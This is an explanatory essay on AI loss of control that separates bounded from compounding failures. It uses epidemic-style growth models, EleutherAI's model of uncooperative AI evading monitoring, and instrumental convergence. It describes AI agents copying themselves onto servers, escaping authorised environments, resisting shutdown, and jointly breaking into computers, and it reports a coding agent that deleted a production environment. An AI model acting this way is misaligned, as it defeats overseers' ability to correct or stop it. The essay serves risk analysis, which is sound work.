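# Bounded and compounding AI failures: how to tell whether a loss of control feeds its own growth

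## What separates a bounded loss of control from a compounding one?

In AI safety, loss of control means that people cannot reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. The term covers a wide range of events, and the worst that researchers discuss end in human extinction. Two events of the same size can differ in whether they feed their own growth, which matters more than size. A bounded loss of control does a certain amount of damage and ends, while in a compounding one the system gains resources, such as money or computers, and uses them to gain more.

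Two hypothetical cases show the difference. An AI agent (a system that carries out tasks over many steps) trades with a company's money and loses $10 million in an afternoon. It has nothing left to trade with, so the loss stops growing. Another agent steals $1 million and spends it on the means to steal more, so that its total take doubles every week. The trading loss is ten times as large at first, but the theft passes it after about 3.3 weeks, since a tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings. The theft totals $16 million after four weeks and about $1 billion after ten.

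Anyone who ranked the two by the damage on day one would have sent help to the wrong place, unless the theft was stopped early. If a bank freezes the thief's accounts after two weeks, for example, the theft ends at $4 million and the early ranking turns out right. The correct ranking depends on how fast the theft grows and how long people need to stop it, neither of which can be read from the damage so far. Delay also does more harm in the theft, where each further week loses as much money as all the earlier weeks together. A week's delay in responding to the bad trades adds nothing to the loss, because the money has already gone.

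### What counts as losing control

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* defines loss of control broadly, as the dangers that arise when people can no longer "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The chapter is part of a voluntary code that helps makers of the most advanced AI models comply with the EU's AI Act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by a large group of experts, defines loss of control more narrowly, as scenarios in which nobody controls the AI systems any longer and regaining control would be "either extremely costly or impossible".

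The higher bar has changed since the survey's 2025 edition, which referred to "no clear path to regaining control" (quoted in Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025, *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*). *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps that phrase. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, compared the definitions then in use and noted that the EU wording does not imply that the loss is irreversible, while the others suggest that recovery may be impossible or extremely difficult. The survey's newer phrase at least separates those two outcomes. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, bases a scheme for emergency planning on this distinction. Where recovery is extremely costly, governments need a plan for responding, and where it is impossible, only work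 done beforehand can help.

The definitions classify the two invented cases differently. The trading agent fits the European Commission's definition because nobody was directing it for an afternoon. It does not fit the stricter definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, because the company had regained control by evening. The theft also falls short of the stricter definition on day one, when freezing a single account would easily end it. Ten weeks later, with a billion dollars spread across many accounts and countries, it may well qualify. A definition based on how hard recovery is therefore covers a growing failure only after most of the growth has happened. The wider definition is more useful for catching growth early, and the difficulty of recovery can be tracked over time.

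Loss of control can be active, where an AI system works against the people overseeing it, or passive, where people stop exercising oversight, for instance because they have come to rely on the system for decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* focuses on the active kind, while *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes both. Either kind can grow. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 14 practitioners in security and related fields, describes operators who check an agent's work less carefully as it proves useful and gradually hand over authority they never meant to give.

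None of these definitions addresses whether a loss of control feeds its own growth. The European Commission's text comes closest. It lists "compounding or cascading" among the features that contribute to a systemic risk, separately from speed and difficulty of reversal, but explains the phrase as one risk setting off other risks or chain reactions. A power failure that shuts down a hospital cascades in that sense, even if the AI system that caused it gained nothing.

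### Four kinds of failure

Sorting failures by how the loss develops over time gives four kinds.

| Kind | How the loss develops | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| One-off | The loss is complete once the event is over | A dropped plate |
| Steady | Harm builds up at a roughly constant rate until someone stops it | A dripping tap |
| Self-limiting | The failure feeds its own growth but soon runs out of what it needs | A paper fire in a metal bin |
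| Compounding | Each gain raises the rate of further gains, and no low ceiling stops them | A fire in a dry forest |

One-off, steady and self-limiting failures are all bounded, though for steady failures only the rate is bounded. The total harm can grow without limit, like the water wasted by a tap that drips forever.

Bollinger and colleagues report a real one-off case from December 2025. An AI coding agent at Amazon Web Services, the cloud-computing company, had a routine bug to fix. It deleted and rebuilt the production environment, the live version of the software, and the service was down for 13 hours. However much the outage harmed customers, it gave the agent nothing that would help it cause another.

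Steady and compounding failures are easy to confuse at the start. If a billing agent has overcharged customers by $1 million and adds another million every week, its total after one week is $2 million, the same as for the theft that doubles every week. After two weeks the totals are $3 million and $4 million, which an investigator with rough figures might not be able to tell apart. After four weeks they are $5 million and $16 million.

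A failure can also cause accelerating harm without compounding. If a company sells a faulty product to twice as many customers each month, the harm doubles each month, but the growth comes from the sales force rather than the fault. In a compounding failure, the gains produce further gains, as when an AI uses stolen money to fund its next theft.

A fire in a bin of paper spreads the same way as a forest fire, with each burning piece lighting the next, but the bin holds less fuel. A forest also has an edge, so "no low ceiling" is a matter of degree. Applying it means judging how much people would lose before the growth stopped on its own.

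The speed of a loss of control doesn't determine whether it compounds. Barrett and colleagues describe a division in the literature between decisive loss of control, an overt and quick takeover, and accumulative loss of control, in which threats and weaknesses build up until a trigger sets off the loss. The quick kind need not be the compounding one. The trading loss took one afternoon and never grew, while a stock that doubles every two years compounds at a pace few people would notice. Persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt a harm in progress, is also distinct from compounding. A billing error buried in old software might last for a decade at the same weekly cost.

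Bounded does not mean small. An automated system that launched nuclear weapons on a false alarm could kill millions of people in what would still be a one-off failure. A steady loss of $1 million a day comes to $3.65 billion over ten years, far more than a compounding theft that somebody catches in its first week. (Stix and colleagues use the label "Bounded LoC" for something else, a grade of severe events that people can contain only with difficulty.)

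Partial repair also has different effects on the two kinds of failure. Repairing 99% of the damage from a one-off failure leaves 1%, but if a compounding failure loses 99% of what it has gained and the rest can still double every week, it returns to its old size in under seven weeks. Gruetzemacher makes the same point about AI systems that resist control: easing the emergency measures before removing the threat brings the original problem back, because such a system may have left dormant copies on scattered devices. He considers accidental cases easier to fix. If several automated systems are driving one another to excess, breaking the link between them ends the problem, much as a trading halt stops a market crash. Accidents can still compound, though. In one of his examples, a group of AI systems compete automatically for resources, and the competition spirals until it drains energy supplies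 or financial markets. The link between the systems keeps feeding the growth until someone cuts it.

### Growth of the harm and growth of the system's control

In the theft that doubles, the victims' losses equal the agent's holdings. This keeps the arithmetic simple, but in general harm and control can grow at different rates.

Suppose an AI system that runs laboratory equipment makes an error and releases a pathogen. The harm compounds because each infected person infects others. But the system gains no money, machines or access from the outbreak, and switching it off would not stop the disease from spreading.

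Now suppose the agent that stole $1 million never steals again, but invests the money and, improbably, doubles it every month. After six months, the victims have still lost $1 million, and statistics on harm would include only one small theft. But the agent now controls $64 million, which it can use to rent computers, hire people who do not know who they are working for, or pay lawyers to keep its accounts open. If it causes a large harm, that will happen after this growth, when the agent is much harder to stop.

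In this second story, the agent's controlled stock grows. This stock is everything the failing system holds and can use, whether money, computers, copies of itself, access to other systems or human allies. Strictly speaking, a loss of control compounds when the controlled stock grows through its own use. Harm is a poor measure of this growth, since an epidemic can look like runaway AI while the AI is doing nothing, and an AI that patiently invests what it holds can look harmless while its stock grows.

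*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On that definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it, because disruption alone is enough. If an AI tool scrambles a hospital's records, for example, the hospital can no longer reliably treat its patients, but the tool has gained no power over the hospital. Chin and colleagues add that control comes in levels, so losing it over something minor need not mean losing it over what matters most. They conclude that AI far short of superintelligence can already cause losses of control in their sense. That is plausible, but it is little help in estimating how many such losses would grow. Judging that requires looking at what the system holds.

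### Why so many goals favour resources and survival

Fires and computer worms spread without goals. A further argument applies to AI systems, which is that pursuing almost any goal gives a system reasons to build up resources under its control and to keep people from taking them away.

Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources unless someone explicitly counteracted those tendencies. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, used the example of a chess-playing robot. If its goal is to play good chess, then "being turned off means that you play no chess", so the robot should try to stay on, even if it has no fear of death. It should also try to acquire resources, because more computing power lets it examine more moves, and money buys computing power. The same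 reasoning applies if the goal is curing a disease or selling shoes.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its usual name, instrumental convergence. Agents pursue final goals for their own sake and instrumental goals because they help with something else. The thesis is that agents with widely different final goals will often converge on the same instrumental ones. Bostrom has reservations about the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, which an agent doesn't need in order to pursue an instrumental goal. Most people, for example, file a tax return because trouble over taxes would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

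The argument may still apply to an agent with a modest goal. Bostrom imagines an agent whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check and recheck that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check is worth less than the one before, but even a tiny gain in certainty is a reason to continue if gathering resources has no downside for the agent and it has nothing better to do.

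The resources an AI system controls grow when it gains them faster than it loses them to defenders, running costs and decay. Seeking resources therefore contributes directly to compounding by increasing the gains, as does avoiding shutdown, which reduces the losses.

It is less clear how far the argument applies to actual systems, and Bostrom himself notes some of its limits. He writes mainly about a hypothetical superintelligence, and holds that a less intelligent agent is less likely to recognise that a given means would serve its ends. An agent with no easy way to acquire resources will often do better to get on with its task. A coding agent with an afternoon's work to do, for example, gains little by acquiring wealth first. Strong rivals may also already hold the resources a latecomer would want. Finally, developers can try to train the tendencies away, as Omohundro's "unless" allows,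 but the argument alone does not show how well they succeed.

A system can also grow without instrumental reasons to do so, if a person tells it to. Having a reason to grow also doesn't make a system able to grow. An agent with every reason to seek money may still spend it faster than it earns it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three things that a severe loss of control would require: sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity. Instrumental convergence bears on the propensity.

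## When does a growing failure take off, and when does it die out?

Whether the controlled stock grows depends on two rates. The gain rate g is the new stock that each existing unit brings in per day. The removal rate m is the share of the stock that defenders, running costs or decay take away per day. If X is the size of the stock, then

dX/dt = (g − m)X

where dX/dt is the speed at which X changes. The stock grows exponentially if g is larger than m and shrinks exponentially if g is smaller. Dividing one rate by the other gives the reproduction number, R = g/m. For copies of an AI agent, R is the average number of further copies that one copy makes before something removes it, because a copy lasts 1/m days on average and makes g copies a day. The stock grows when R is above 1.

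Suppose one copy of an agent escapes onto rented servers, and each copy makes another every five days on average (g = 0.2). If defenders delete copies at a rate of a quarter of them a day (m = 0.25), a copy lasts four days on average and R is 0.8. The first copy then leads to an average of 0.8 copies in the next generation and 0.64 in the one after. Counting the first copy, the average total is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1/(1 − R) = 5 copies.

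If defenders delete only a tenth of the copies each day (m = 0.1), a copy lasts ten days on average and R is 2. The expected number of copies then doubles about every 7 days and reaches about 20 after 30 days. The agent copies itself equally fast in both cases, so its abilities alone don't determine whether it takes off.

### The part that luck plays

The equation describes averages, but copies come in whole numbers, and a single early deletion can end the growth. A birth-death process accounts for this by having each copy either make another copy or disappear, at fixed rates and independently of the rest. It is a type of branching process, which is a family tree where each member has a random number of children.

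The chance of dying out follows from looking at the first event. Take g = 0.2 and m = 0.1, and let q be the chance that the family of one copy eventually dies out. Copying happens at twice the rate of deletion, so the first event is a deletion with probability 1/3 and a copying with probability 2/3. A deletion ends the family. After a copying there are two copies, and both of their families must die out, which has probability q². Therefore

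q = 1/3 + (2/3)q²

The solutions are 1/2 and 1, and the smaller one is correct when R is above 1. In general, a failure that starts with one copy dies out with probability 1/R when R is above 1, and is certain to die out otherwise. *Emergence failure of early epidemics* credits this result to the statistician David Kendall and uses the same first-event reasoning for more complicated cases. If the failure starts with j copies, all j families must die out, so the probability is (1/R) to the power j. *Advancing Mathematical Epidemiology and Chemical Reaction Network Theory via Synergies Between Them* gives this formula. With R = 2, five copies die out with probability 1/32, or about 3%.

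The average of 20 copies after 30 days therefore combines the roughly 49% of cases in which no copies are left with the other 51%, which have about 39 copies on average. Investigators mostly see the second group, because a failure that dies out in its first week may go unnoticed. The surviving failures tend to have grown unusually fast at first by chance, so their early growth overstates the underlying rate.

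Outcomes also vary widely when R is below 1. Drake (2005) calculated in *Limits to Forecasting Precision for Outbreaks of Directly Transmitted Diseases* that the standard deviation of an outbreak's final size exceeds its mean unless removal is more than about 2.41 times as fast as transmission. In the example with R = 0.8, removal is 1.25 times as fast, and the total has a mean of 5 copies and a standard deviation of about 13. The first copy disappears without making another in 56% of cases, while about 1.5% of cases reach 50 copies or more. A single incident that reaches 50 copies or dies out early is therefore only weak evidence about whether R is above 1.

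The timing of the first events may not help either. In the simulated epidemics in *Estimating the Probability of a Major Outbreak*, the timing of the first few deaths had essentially no power to predict whether an outbreak would become major, even though the researchers knew the disease's properties exactly.

The size of the initial outbreak matters most when R is barely above 1. *Near-critical SIR epidemic on a random graph with given degrees* gives the example of a population of about a million and an R of about 1.01. If the first infected people have fewer than 10 contacts in total, the outbreak will very probably die out. If they have far more than 100, a large epidemic is very likely.

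### A steady supply of new copies

An R below 1 means that each family of copies dies out, but new families may keep appearing. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, considers a company whose coding agents may copy themselves to work on large tasks. A small fraction of the copies start spawning outside the authorised environment. If U is the number of unauthorised copies, b the average number of successors each one leaves, and F the number of new arrivals per generation, then

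U (next generation) = bU + F

Ten arrivals per generation with b = 0.8 produce a steady failure, in which the number of copies settles at F/(1 − b), or 50. Each arrival adds 5 copies over time, as the single escaped copy did above.

If the authorised population grows exponentially, however, escapes grow with it, and the number of unauthorised copies eventually grows at the same rate. A chart of their numbers would look like compounding, but the copies are not compounding, because their own gains don't drive the growth. Faster deletion lowers their number at any given time but doesn't change the growth rate, so the company has to reduce escapes to stop the growth.

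### Ceilings that early data do not reveal

Nothing grows exponentially forever. A thief runs out of accounts it can reach, and a computer worm runs out of vulnerable machines. The simplest way to add a ceiling L is the logistic equation,

dX/dt = rX(1 − X/L)

where r is the early net growth rate, g − m. While X is far below L, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. It starts to slow when X reaches half of L, and stops at L.

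The table applies this to the escaped agent with r = 0.1 a day, ignoring luck. One version has room for 1,000 copies and the other for a million.

| Day | Copies if the ceiling is 1,000 | Copies if the ceiling is 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 19.7 | 20.1 |
| 60 | 288 | 403 |
| 100 | 957 | about 21,600 |

After a month the two cases differ by less than half a copy, far less than the variation due to chance, even though the first failure is self-limiting and the second is, for practical purposes, compounding.

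Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* that better data would not necessarily help, because early observations contain a lot of information about the growth rate but very little about what will eventually slow it. They construct a family of curves that are exactly exponential until they reach half their ceiling. Below that point, nobody could work out the ceiling, even from infinitely many perfect measurements. Fitting a logistic curve to early data still produces an estimate of the ceiling, but the estimate's precision comes from the assumed shape of the curve.

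Forecasters who fit such curves often conclude that the slowdown is near. Sandberg and colleagues cite a paper from July 2020 that predicted COVID-19 would peak that October, with about 14 million infections in total. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times that many cases. Using Spanish data, Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, similarly found that a slowdown in new infections during the growth phase could not be used to predict when the peak would come or whether the measures in force would be enough to cause it.

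To find the limit on a failure's growth, an investigator therefore has to look at what the failure uses to grow, for example by counting the accounts a stolen password opens. That count can go out of date if the system finds a new kind of target.

### How much time defenders have

The doubling time is about 0.69/(g − m). If people take D days to notice a failure, decide what to do and act, the stock multiplies by 2 to the power D/(doubling time) in that time. A response time is therefore hard to judge without knowing the doubling time. If the stock doubles every 7 days, it grows by 22% during a two-day response and 16-fold during a four-week response. If it doubles every 12 hours, it grows 16-fold during the two-day response.

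Drake modelled outbreaks that begin with R above 1 and come under control only after a delay. The average final size grew roughly exponentially with the delay, and it grew faster when R started at 2 than when it started at about 1.1. The escaped agent follows the same pattern. If defenders act on day 30 and raise the removal rate from 0.1 to 0.4, R falls to 0.5, and the 20 or so existing copies make about 20 more before they die out. Acting a week earlier would halve both the number of existing copies and the number they go on to make.

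That calculation assumes that defenders can remove a given share of the copies however many there are. But a team of people may have a fixed capacity. Suppose the team can delete at most five copies a day on top of normal losses. The number of copies grows by about 10% a day, so it rises by more than five a day once it passes 50, which takes about 39 days at the average rate. If the team starts on day 35, it can eventually remove every copy, but if it starts on day 45, the number keeps growing despite the deletions.

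### Absolute size and share

A holder's resources can grow without its share of the total growing. Suppose a holder has 0.1% of all resources and grows 10% a year, while everyone else's holdings grow 3%. The holder starts with 1 unit for every 999 that others own, and this ratio rises by a factor of 1.10/1.03, or about 1.068, each year. The holder has half of all resources after ln(999)/ln(1.068), or about 105, years. If it grew at 3% like everyone else, its share would stay at 0.1%, although its holdings would be 22 times as large after the same 105 years. If it instead doubled every week while everyone else's holdings stayed constant, it would reach half in about ten weeks.

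In general, if the holder grows at rate a and the rest at rate b, the share s changes according to

ds/dt = (a − b)s(1 − s)

This is the logistic equation with a ceiling of 100%. Only the difference between the growth rates matters, so a boom that raises every growth rate by the same amount doesn't affect anyone's share.

Epidemiologists also distinguish the number of infected people from the infected fraction when a disease spreads in a growing population. *Stochastic Epidemics in Growing Populations* shows that while the fraction is small, the number behaves almost like a birth-death process. The number can rise while the fraction falls if the population grows faster.

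Some dangers depend on how many copies of an agent are running, and others on how large their share is. A thousand copies might be enough to disable a hospital network, whatever share of the world's computers they run on. Share matters when the danger is that the copies outbid everyone else in a market or outnumber the systems that monitor for misbehaviour.

### EleutherAI's model of cooperative and uncooperative AI

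In 2026, EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, modelled how two kinds of AI labour compete for shares of the work of developing new AI. Cooperative labour supports human oversight and tends to produce successors that do the same. Uncooperative labour undermines oversight and tends to produce more uncooperative labour. Human developers and cooperative AI also produce some uncooperative AI by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage, but in the model there is no leakage in the other direction.

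In simplified notation, u is the uncooperative share of AI labour, c = 1 − u is the cooperative share, and h is the ratio of human labour to AI labour. A prime marks the change per unit of growth in AI labour, where one unit is a factor of about 2.7.

| Quantity | Equation |
|---|---|
| Uncooperative share | u′ = γ(N/T − u) |
| New uncooperative labour | N = (1 − f)(ℓc + jh + pu) |
| All new labour | T = c + h + pu − δf(ℓc + jh + pu) |
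| Human labour relative to AI labour | h′ = −h |
| Problems documented but not fixed | d′ = D/T − ρd − d, with D = w(c + h/α) |
| Problems fixed | s′ = ρd − s |
| Ways for misbehaviour to escape notice | v′ = V/T − v, with V = zT + εwu |
| Fraction of misbehaviour fixed | f = s/(d + s + v) |

In the first line, the uncooperative share moves towards its share of new production at a turnover speed γ. New uncooperative labour comes from AI leakage (ℓ), human leakage (j) and self-propagation (p), minus the fraction f that developers intercept. Filters destroy a portion δ of the intercepted labour, and developers redirect the rest to cooperative work. In the next lines, monitoring competes with evasion. People and cooperative AI document problems with productivity w and fix them at rate ρ, while systems become harder to observe as they grow (z) and uncooperative AI works on hiding (ε). Both pools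 have the same growth factor, which cancels out, so a faster takeoff leads to the same outcome sooner.

EleutherAI set central values from published evidence where there was any, then drew seven parameters at random from these ranges:

| Parameter | Central value | Sampled range |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage from cooperative AI (ℓ) | 0.062 | 0.006–0.22 in 82% of draws, 0.22–0.95 in the rest |
| Leakage from human developers (j) | 0.062 | 0.045–0.085 |
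| Self-propagation relative to cooperative AI (p) | 1 | 0.85–1.35 |
| Advantage of evasion over monitoring (ε) | 2 | 0.73–5.48 |
| Share of misbehaviour documented today | 50% | 30–90% |
| The same share in the long run, if cooperative AI dominates | 50% | 5–95% |
| AI's productivity at monitoring relative to people's (α) | 1 | 1/3–3 |

The model starts with 5% of AI labour uncooperative and human labour worth five times AI labour. With the central values, about 5.1% of new labour is uncooperative at that point, so the share barely moves. If human labour became negligible and nothing else changed, 8% of new labour would be uncooperative, because existing uncooperative labour would do more of the building. The share therefore climbs as AI takes over the work. The growing uncooperative pool also adds to evasion, which lowers the fraction that developers fix.

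On the central path, the uncooperative share settles at about 25%, and EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk. At 25%, the equations imply a reproduction number of about 0.84, so the share would shrink without leakage, much like Cadotte's unauthorised copies. But if evasion cut the fraction that gets fixed to nearly zero, the reproduction number would rise to 1, and leakage would then push the uncooperative share towards 100%.

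In 35% of the random draws, the simulated world stays below the 10% line in the long run. The central path would also stay below it if AI leakage were half the estimate, if uncooperative AI propagated about 30% less effectively than cooperative AI, or if developers invested about three times as much in monitoring. Developers would have to fix known problems six times as fast to achieve the same, and even an extremely high rate of fixing leaves the share at about 8%, because they can fix only what they have observed.

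The misbehaviour that developers observe gives some warning. Overall, 35% of worlds end well. The figure is 60% among worlds where observed misbehaviour is no higher than today's level when AI labour equals human labour, and 29% among worlds where it is higher. But for every good path in the sample, there is a bad one whose observed misbehaviour stays within two percentage points of it indefinitely.

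These percentages describe the sampled ranges, and several of the ranges rest on little evidence. Most importantly, EleutherAI acknowledges that little of today's misbehaviour is self-propagating, but counts all of it that way because it expects this to change. If only a tenth of misbehaviour propagates itself, the uncooperative share ends at around 1.5% instead of 25%, which changes a high-risk result into a reassuring one. EleutherAI's summary for general readers, *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, accordingly treats the shift to misbehaviour that no longer needs human help as the most important thing to understand.

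The model also leaves out much of what would happen in a real contest, including policy responses to bad news, monitors that flag cooperative work by mistake, and attacks by a large uncooperative pool on the cooperative one. EleutherAI therefore considers the results less informative above the 10% line. When it let leakage and self-propagation vary widely over time, with occasional extreme swings, the proportion of worlds that stayed below 10% fell from 35% to 20%. Unlucky periods could do lasting damage, and lucky periods added little lasting safety to offset it.

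### Where constant rates mislead

Defenders learn, which raises the removal rate, m. Drake notes that in the 2003 outbreak of SARS, a severe respiratory disease, the average time from first symptoms to isolation in hospital fell from about six days to about two by the fourth week. A threefold improvement against the escaped agent would raise m from 0.1 to 0.3 and lower R from 2 to 0.67, so a forecast based on the first week would wrongly predict a takeoff. But m can also fall over time if the copies that defenders miss multiply and pass on whatever hid them. Cadotte compares this to antimicrobial drugs, which clear the susceptible germs and leave the resistant ones to cause later infections.

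The gain rate may also depend on the size of the stock. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model a population of N agents that work together to break into computers and set up more agents. During each attempt the population loses a fraction μ of its members, and a success adds κ new agents per existing one. If p(N) is the chance that the joint attempt succeeds, the population grows when p(N) is above μ/κ. Larger groups can search more possibilities and share what they find, so p(N) rises with N:

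p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(N/N₀)^(−β)

where p₀ is the success rate in a test with N₀ agents and β measures how much collaboration helps.

In their example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, growth requires a 20% success rate, and β is 0.035. A laboratory that tested 16 agents would see the population decline, but a group of more than about 463 of the same agents would grow. Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, while its published results on security tasks cover groups of at most 16 agents.

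This is a toy model, and the threshold of 463 is very sensitive to β, which nobody has measured for this kind of task. Doubling β lowers the threshold to about 86, and halving it raises the threshold to about 13,400. The model also assumes that there are always enough targets and that a large population is no easier to detect than a small one. Even so, if collaboration helps enough, R measured in a small group can be below 1 even when R in a large group is above 1.

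Mixing different agents, or changing the defences, can have a similar effect. Cadotte gives an example with two types of agent, where one might supply stolen passwords and the other computing power. Either type alone shrinks by a quarter each generation. If they start together at one unit each, they grow to a total of about 128 after 15 generations.

In another of Cadotte's examples, agents can live in two places and defenders have two security settings. Under the first setting, each agent in place B leaves two successors in place A, and agents in A leave none. The second setting does the reverse. Either setting wipes out the population within two generations if defenders keep it on. If they start with the first setting and switch after each generation, a population that starts in B doubles every generation. For a less extreme version, Cadotte proves that keeping each setting for at least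 two generations guarantees decline.

The extinction formula also assumes that copies survive or die independently, as *Will an outbreak exceed available resources for control?* makes explicit for infections. Five copies that share one cloud account could all disappear when the provider closes it, so the 3% chance of dying out would be far too low. Correlation can also make a model underestimate the chance of a takeoff. Suppose there is a 50% chance that defenders have a tool that detects the agent. They remove copies at a rate of 0.4 a day with the tool and 0.05 without it. The average rate of 0.225 gives an R of about 0.89 when g is 0.2, so a model that used the average would predict certain extinction. But R is either 0.5 or 4. Starting from five copies, the agent dies out if defenders have the tool and almost certainly takes off if they don't, so the chance of a takeoff is about 50%.

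## Which tests tell the two apart in a real case?

Investigators rarely know the gain rate or the removal rate in the first days of an incident. They can often find out sooner what the system holds, how it got it and who could take it away. No standard tests exist for judging from these facts whether a failure is bounded or compounding, so the six below combine ideas from epidemiology, safety engineering and research on AI risk.

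| Test | Question | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | Does the system end up holding something it can use? | Its money, passwords, permissions and running copies before and after the event |
| Loop | Does it use that to get more? | Earlier gains that paid for later ones, or growth that stops when someone freezes the gains |
| Net growth | Does it gain faster than it loses? | Additions and removals over several periods of equal length |
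| Independence | Does the process continue after someone stops the original system? | The result of a shutdown, and a search for copies, contracts and helpers elsewhere |
| Ceiling | What runs out first, and how much do people lose by then? | A count of the accounts, machines or funds within reach |
| Correction | Does the growth weaken those who could stop it? | The defenders' staffing, access and response times as the failure grows |

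A loss of control compounds only if the system gains something and that gain speeds up the next one. Many incidents involve no gain. Bollinger and colleagues point out that a chatbot getting around one of its safety rules is technically a loss of control, but the chatbot usually ends up with nothing it didn't have before. If a system does gain something but leaves it unused, that gain does not speed up the next one.

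Net growth then determines whether the failure expands. The ceiling determines how far it can expand, which distinguishes a self-limiting failure from a compounding one. Independence and correction determine whether people can still reverse it.

### From one bad order to a growing budget

Suppose a company gives an AI agent $100,000 a month to buy office supplies, which is as much as its offices need. One month, a faulty stock count leads the agent to order $20,000 of printer paper that nobody needs. The agent gains nothing from the mistake, and the failure is one-off. If the same fault recurs every month, the failure is steady.

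Under a different budget rule, each month's budget equals whatever the agent spent the month before. A single $20,000 mistake then leaves the agent with $120,000 to spend every month. The agent has gained spending power, but there is no loop, because the larger budget does not lead to a still larger one. If the agent spends it all, the company wastes $20,000 a month.

If the fault adds 20% to every order instead of a single $20,000, the agent spends $120,000 in the first month, $144,000 in the second and about $173,000 in the third. Each budget now leads to a bigger one. The growth comes from what the agent already controls, even though the agent has no wish to grow and the loop runs through the company's own accounting rule.

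An investigator could check whether the budget rule is driving the growth in overspending by holding the budget at $100,000 for a few months. If the overspending stays at $20,000 a month, the rule was driving the growth. If it keeps rising at the old pace, something else is causing the growth, perhaps new hires who need supplies.

Whether the budget grows depends on how much the finance department cuts. Suppose its staff review each month's spending and set the next budget some percentage below that total, but never below $100,000. A 25% cut brings the budget back to $100,000 every time, so the company loses $20,000 a month. With a 10% cut, the budget grows by 8% a month and doubles about every nine months. The dividing line is a cut of one-sixth, which exactly cancels the 20% overspend.

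### Does the verdict describe the system or its surroundings?

The agent was identical under both cuts, so the tests describe the finance department as much as the AI. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty. *Complexity of the Basic Reproduction Number (R0)* (Delamater, Street and colleagues, 2019) explains that the number of people one infected person infects depends not only on the disease but also on how often people meet, which varies with crowding, social organisation and the season. A 2017 review found feasible R0 values for measles ranging from 3.7 to 203.3.

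A test result therefore applies only to a system in one place at one time. A laboratory cannot certify that an AI model's failures will be bounded everywhere, and a company that halves its finance staff has to repeat the tests. The result's dependence on the surroundings is also useful, because the surroundings are often easier to change than the AI.

An investigator can estimate growth with and without the current defences to show how much it depends on them. Epidemiologists make a similar distinction between R0, which assumes that everyone is susceptible, and the effective reproduction number, which accounts for existing immunity. An investigator can also consider the worst case, as safety engineers do when they define a hazard, which Barrett and colleagues explain is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. For the purchasing agent, the worst case is that the finance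 department makes no cuts, so the budget grows by 20% a month and doubles in less than four months.

### How far the overspending goes and who can stop it

If the 10% cut stays in place and the agent pays with a company card limited to $150,000 a month, it reaches the limit in the fourth month. The growth is self-limiting, but the agent still wastes $50,000 a month from then on. Without the card limit, the next limit is the company's money. If the company has $5 million to spare, the unnecessary purchases use it up in about 23 months, and more than half of the loss falls in the last six.

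Reaching that ceiling would ruin the owners, but the wider economy would lose only one firm, so whether the ceiling is low depends on who is judging. An investigator should therefore state it as an amount and say who would bear the loss. The growth curve is a poor source for that amount. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) found this for logistic growth, even when the data reach the middle of the curve. The card agreement is a better source and takes only a few minutes to read.

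So far, switching off the agent ends the overspending. If the agent has also signed three-year supply contracts worth $40,000 a month, those payments continue after the shutdown. The failure is then persistent, but the payments do not grow. If the company has instead installed the same software in 11 branch offices, each with its own budget under the same rule, stopping the agent at head office leaves 11 budgets growing. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a real AI system could keep running despite attempts to shut it down if it can copy itself to new hardware, or deter or block people who try to regain control.

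The last change is to the number of people who make the cuts. Suppose the finance department has 12 reviewers, who could cut 25% if they gave the problem their full attention, and the largest cut they can make is proportional to their number. Their salaries come out of the same overhead budget as the supplies, so the company lets reviewers go as spending on supplies rises. Eight reviewers can cut at most one-sixth, which is just enough to hold the agent's budget level, so with seven the budget grows even if they cut as much as they can.

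Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt (2025) describe this pattern in general terms in *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe*. A threat weakens the capacity to respond to it, which lets the threat grow. Organised crime, for instance, does this by intimidating witnesses and corrupting the police. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt argue that the point of no return typically comes well before the victim is powerless. In the reviewer example, it comes when more than half of the reviewers are still at work.

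Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt also divide the capacity to respond into three parts, so an investigator can check each one. Losing reviewers reduces the capacity to act. If the agent writes the spending reports that managers read, the company may also lose the capacity to notice the problem and work out what to do. And if branch managers like having full cupboards and refuse to support cuts, the company loses the capacity to coordinate. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt admit they have no tight argument that most existential risks follow this pattern, but the correction test requires only that some failures do.

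### Four cases that are hard to classify

Suppose an AI agent deletes the only copies of a country's land records. Nobody can undo the damage, but the failure is one-off because the agent has gained nothing. The correction test measures whether people can stop a failure from growing, not whether they can repair the harm, so severity has to be assessed separately.

Such damage can also change whether other failures compound. If the agent instead locks a security team out of their own tools, it still gains nothing. But if that team was deleting copies of the escaped agent from the earlier example, the lockout could lower the removal rate enough for the copies to multiply. Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt compare such broad weakening to HIV, which makes otherwise minor infections fatal.

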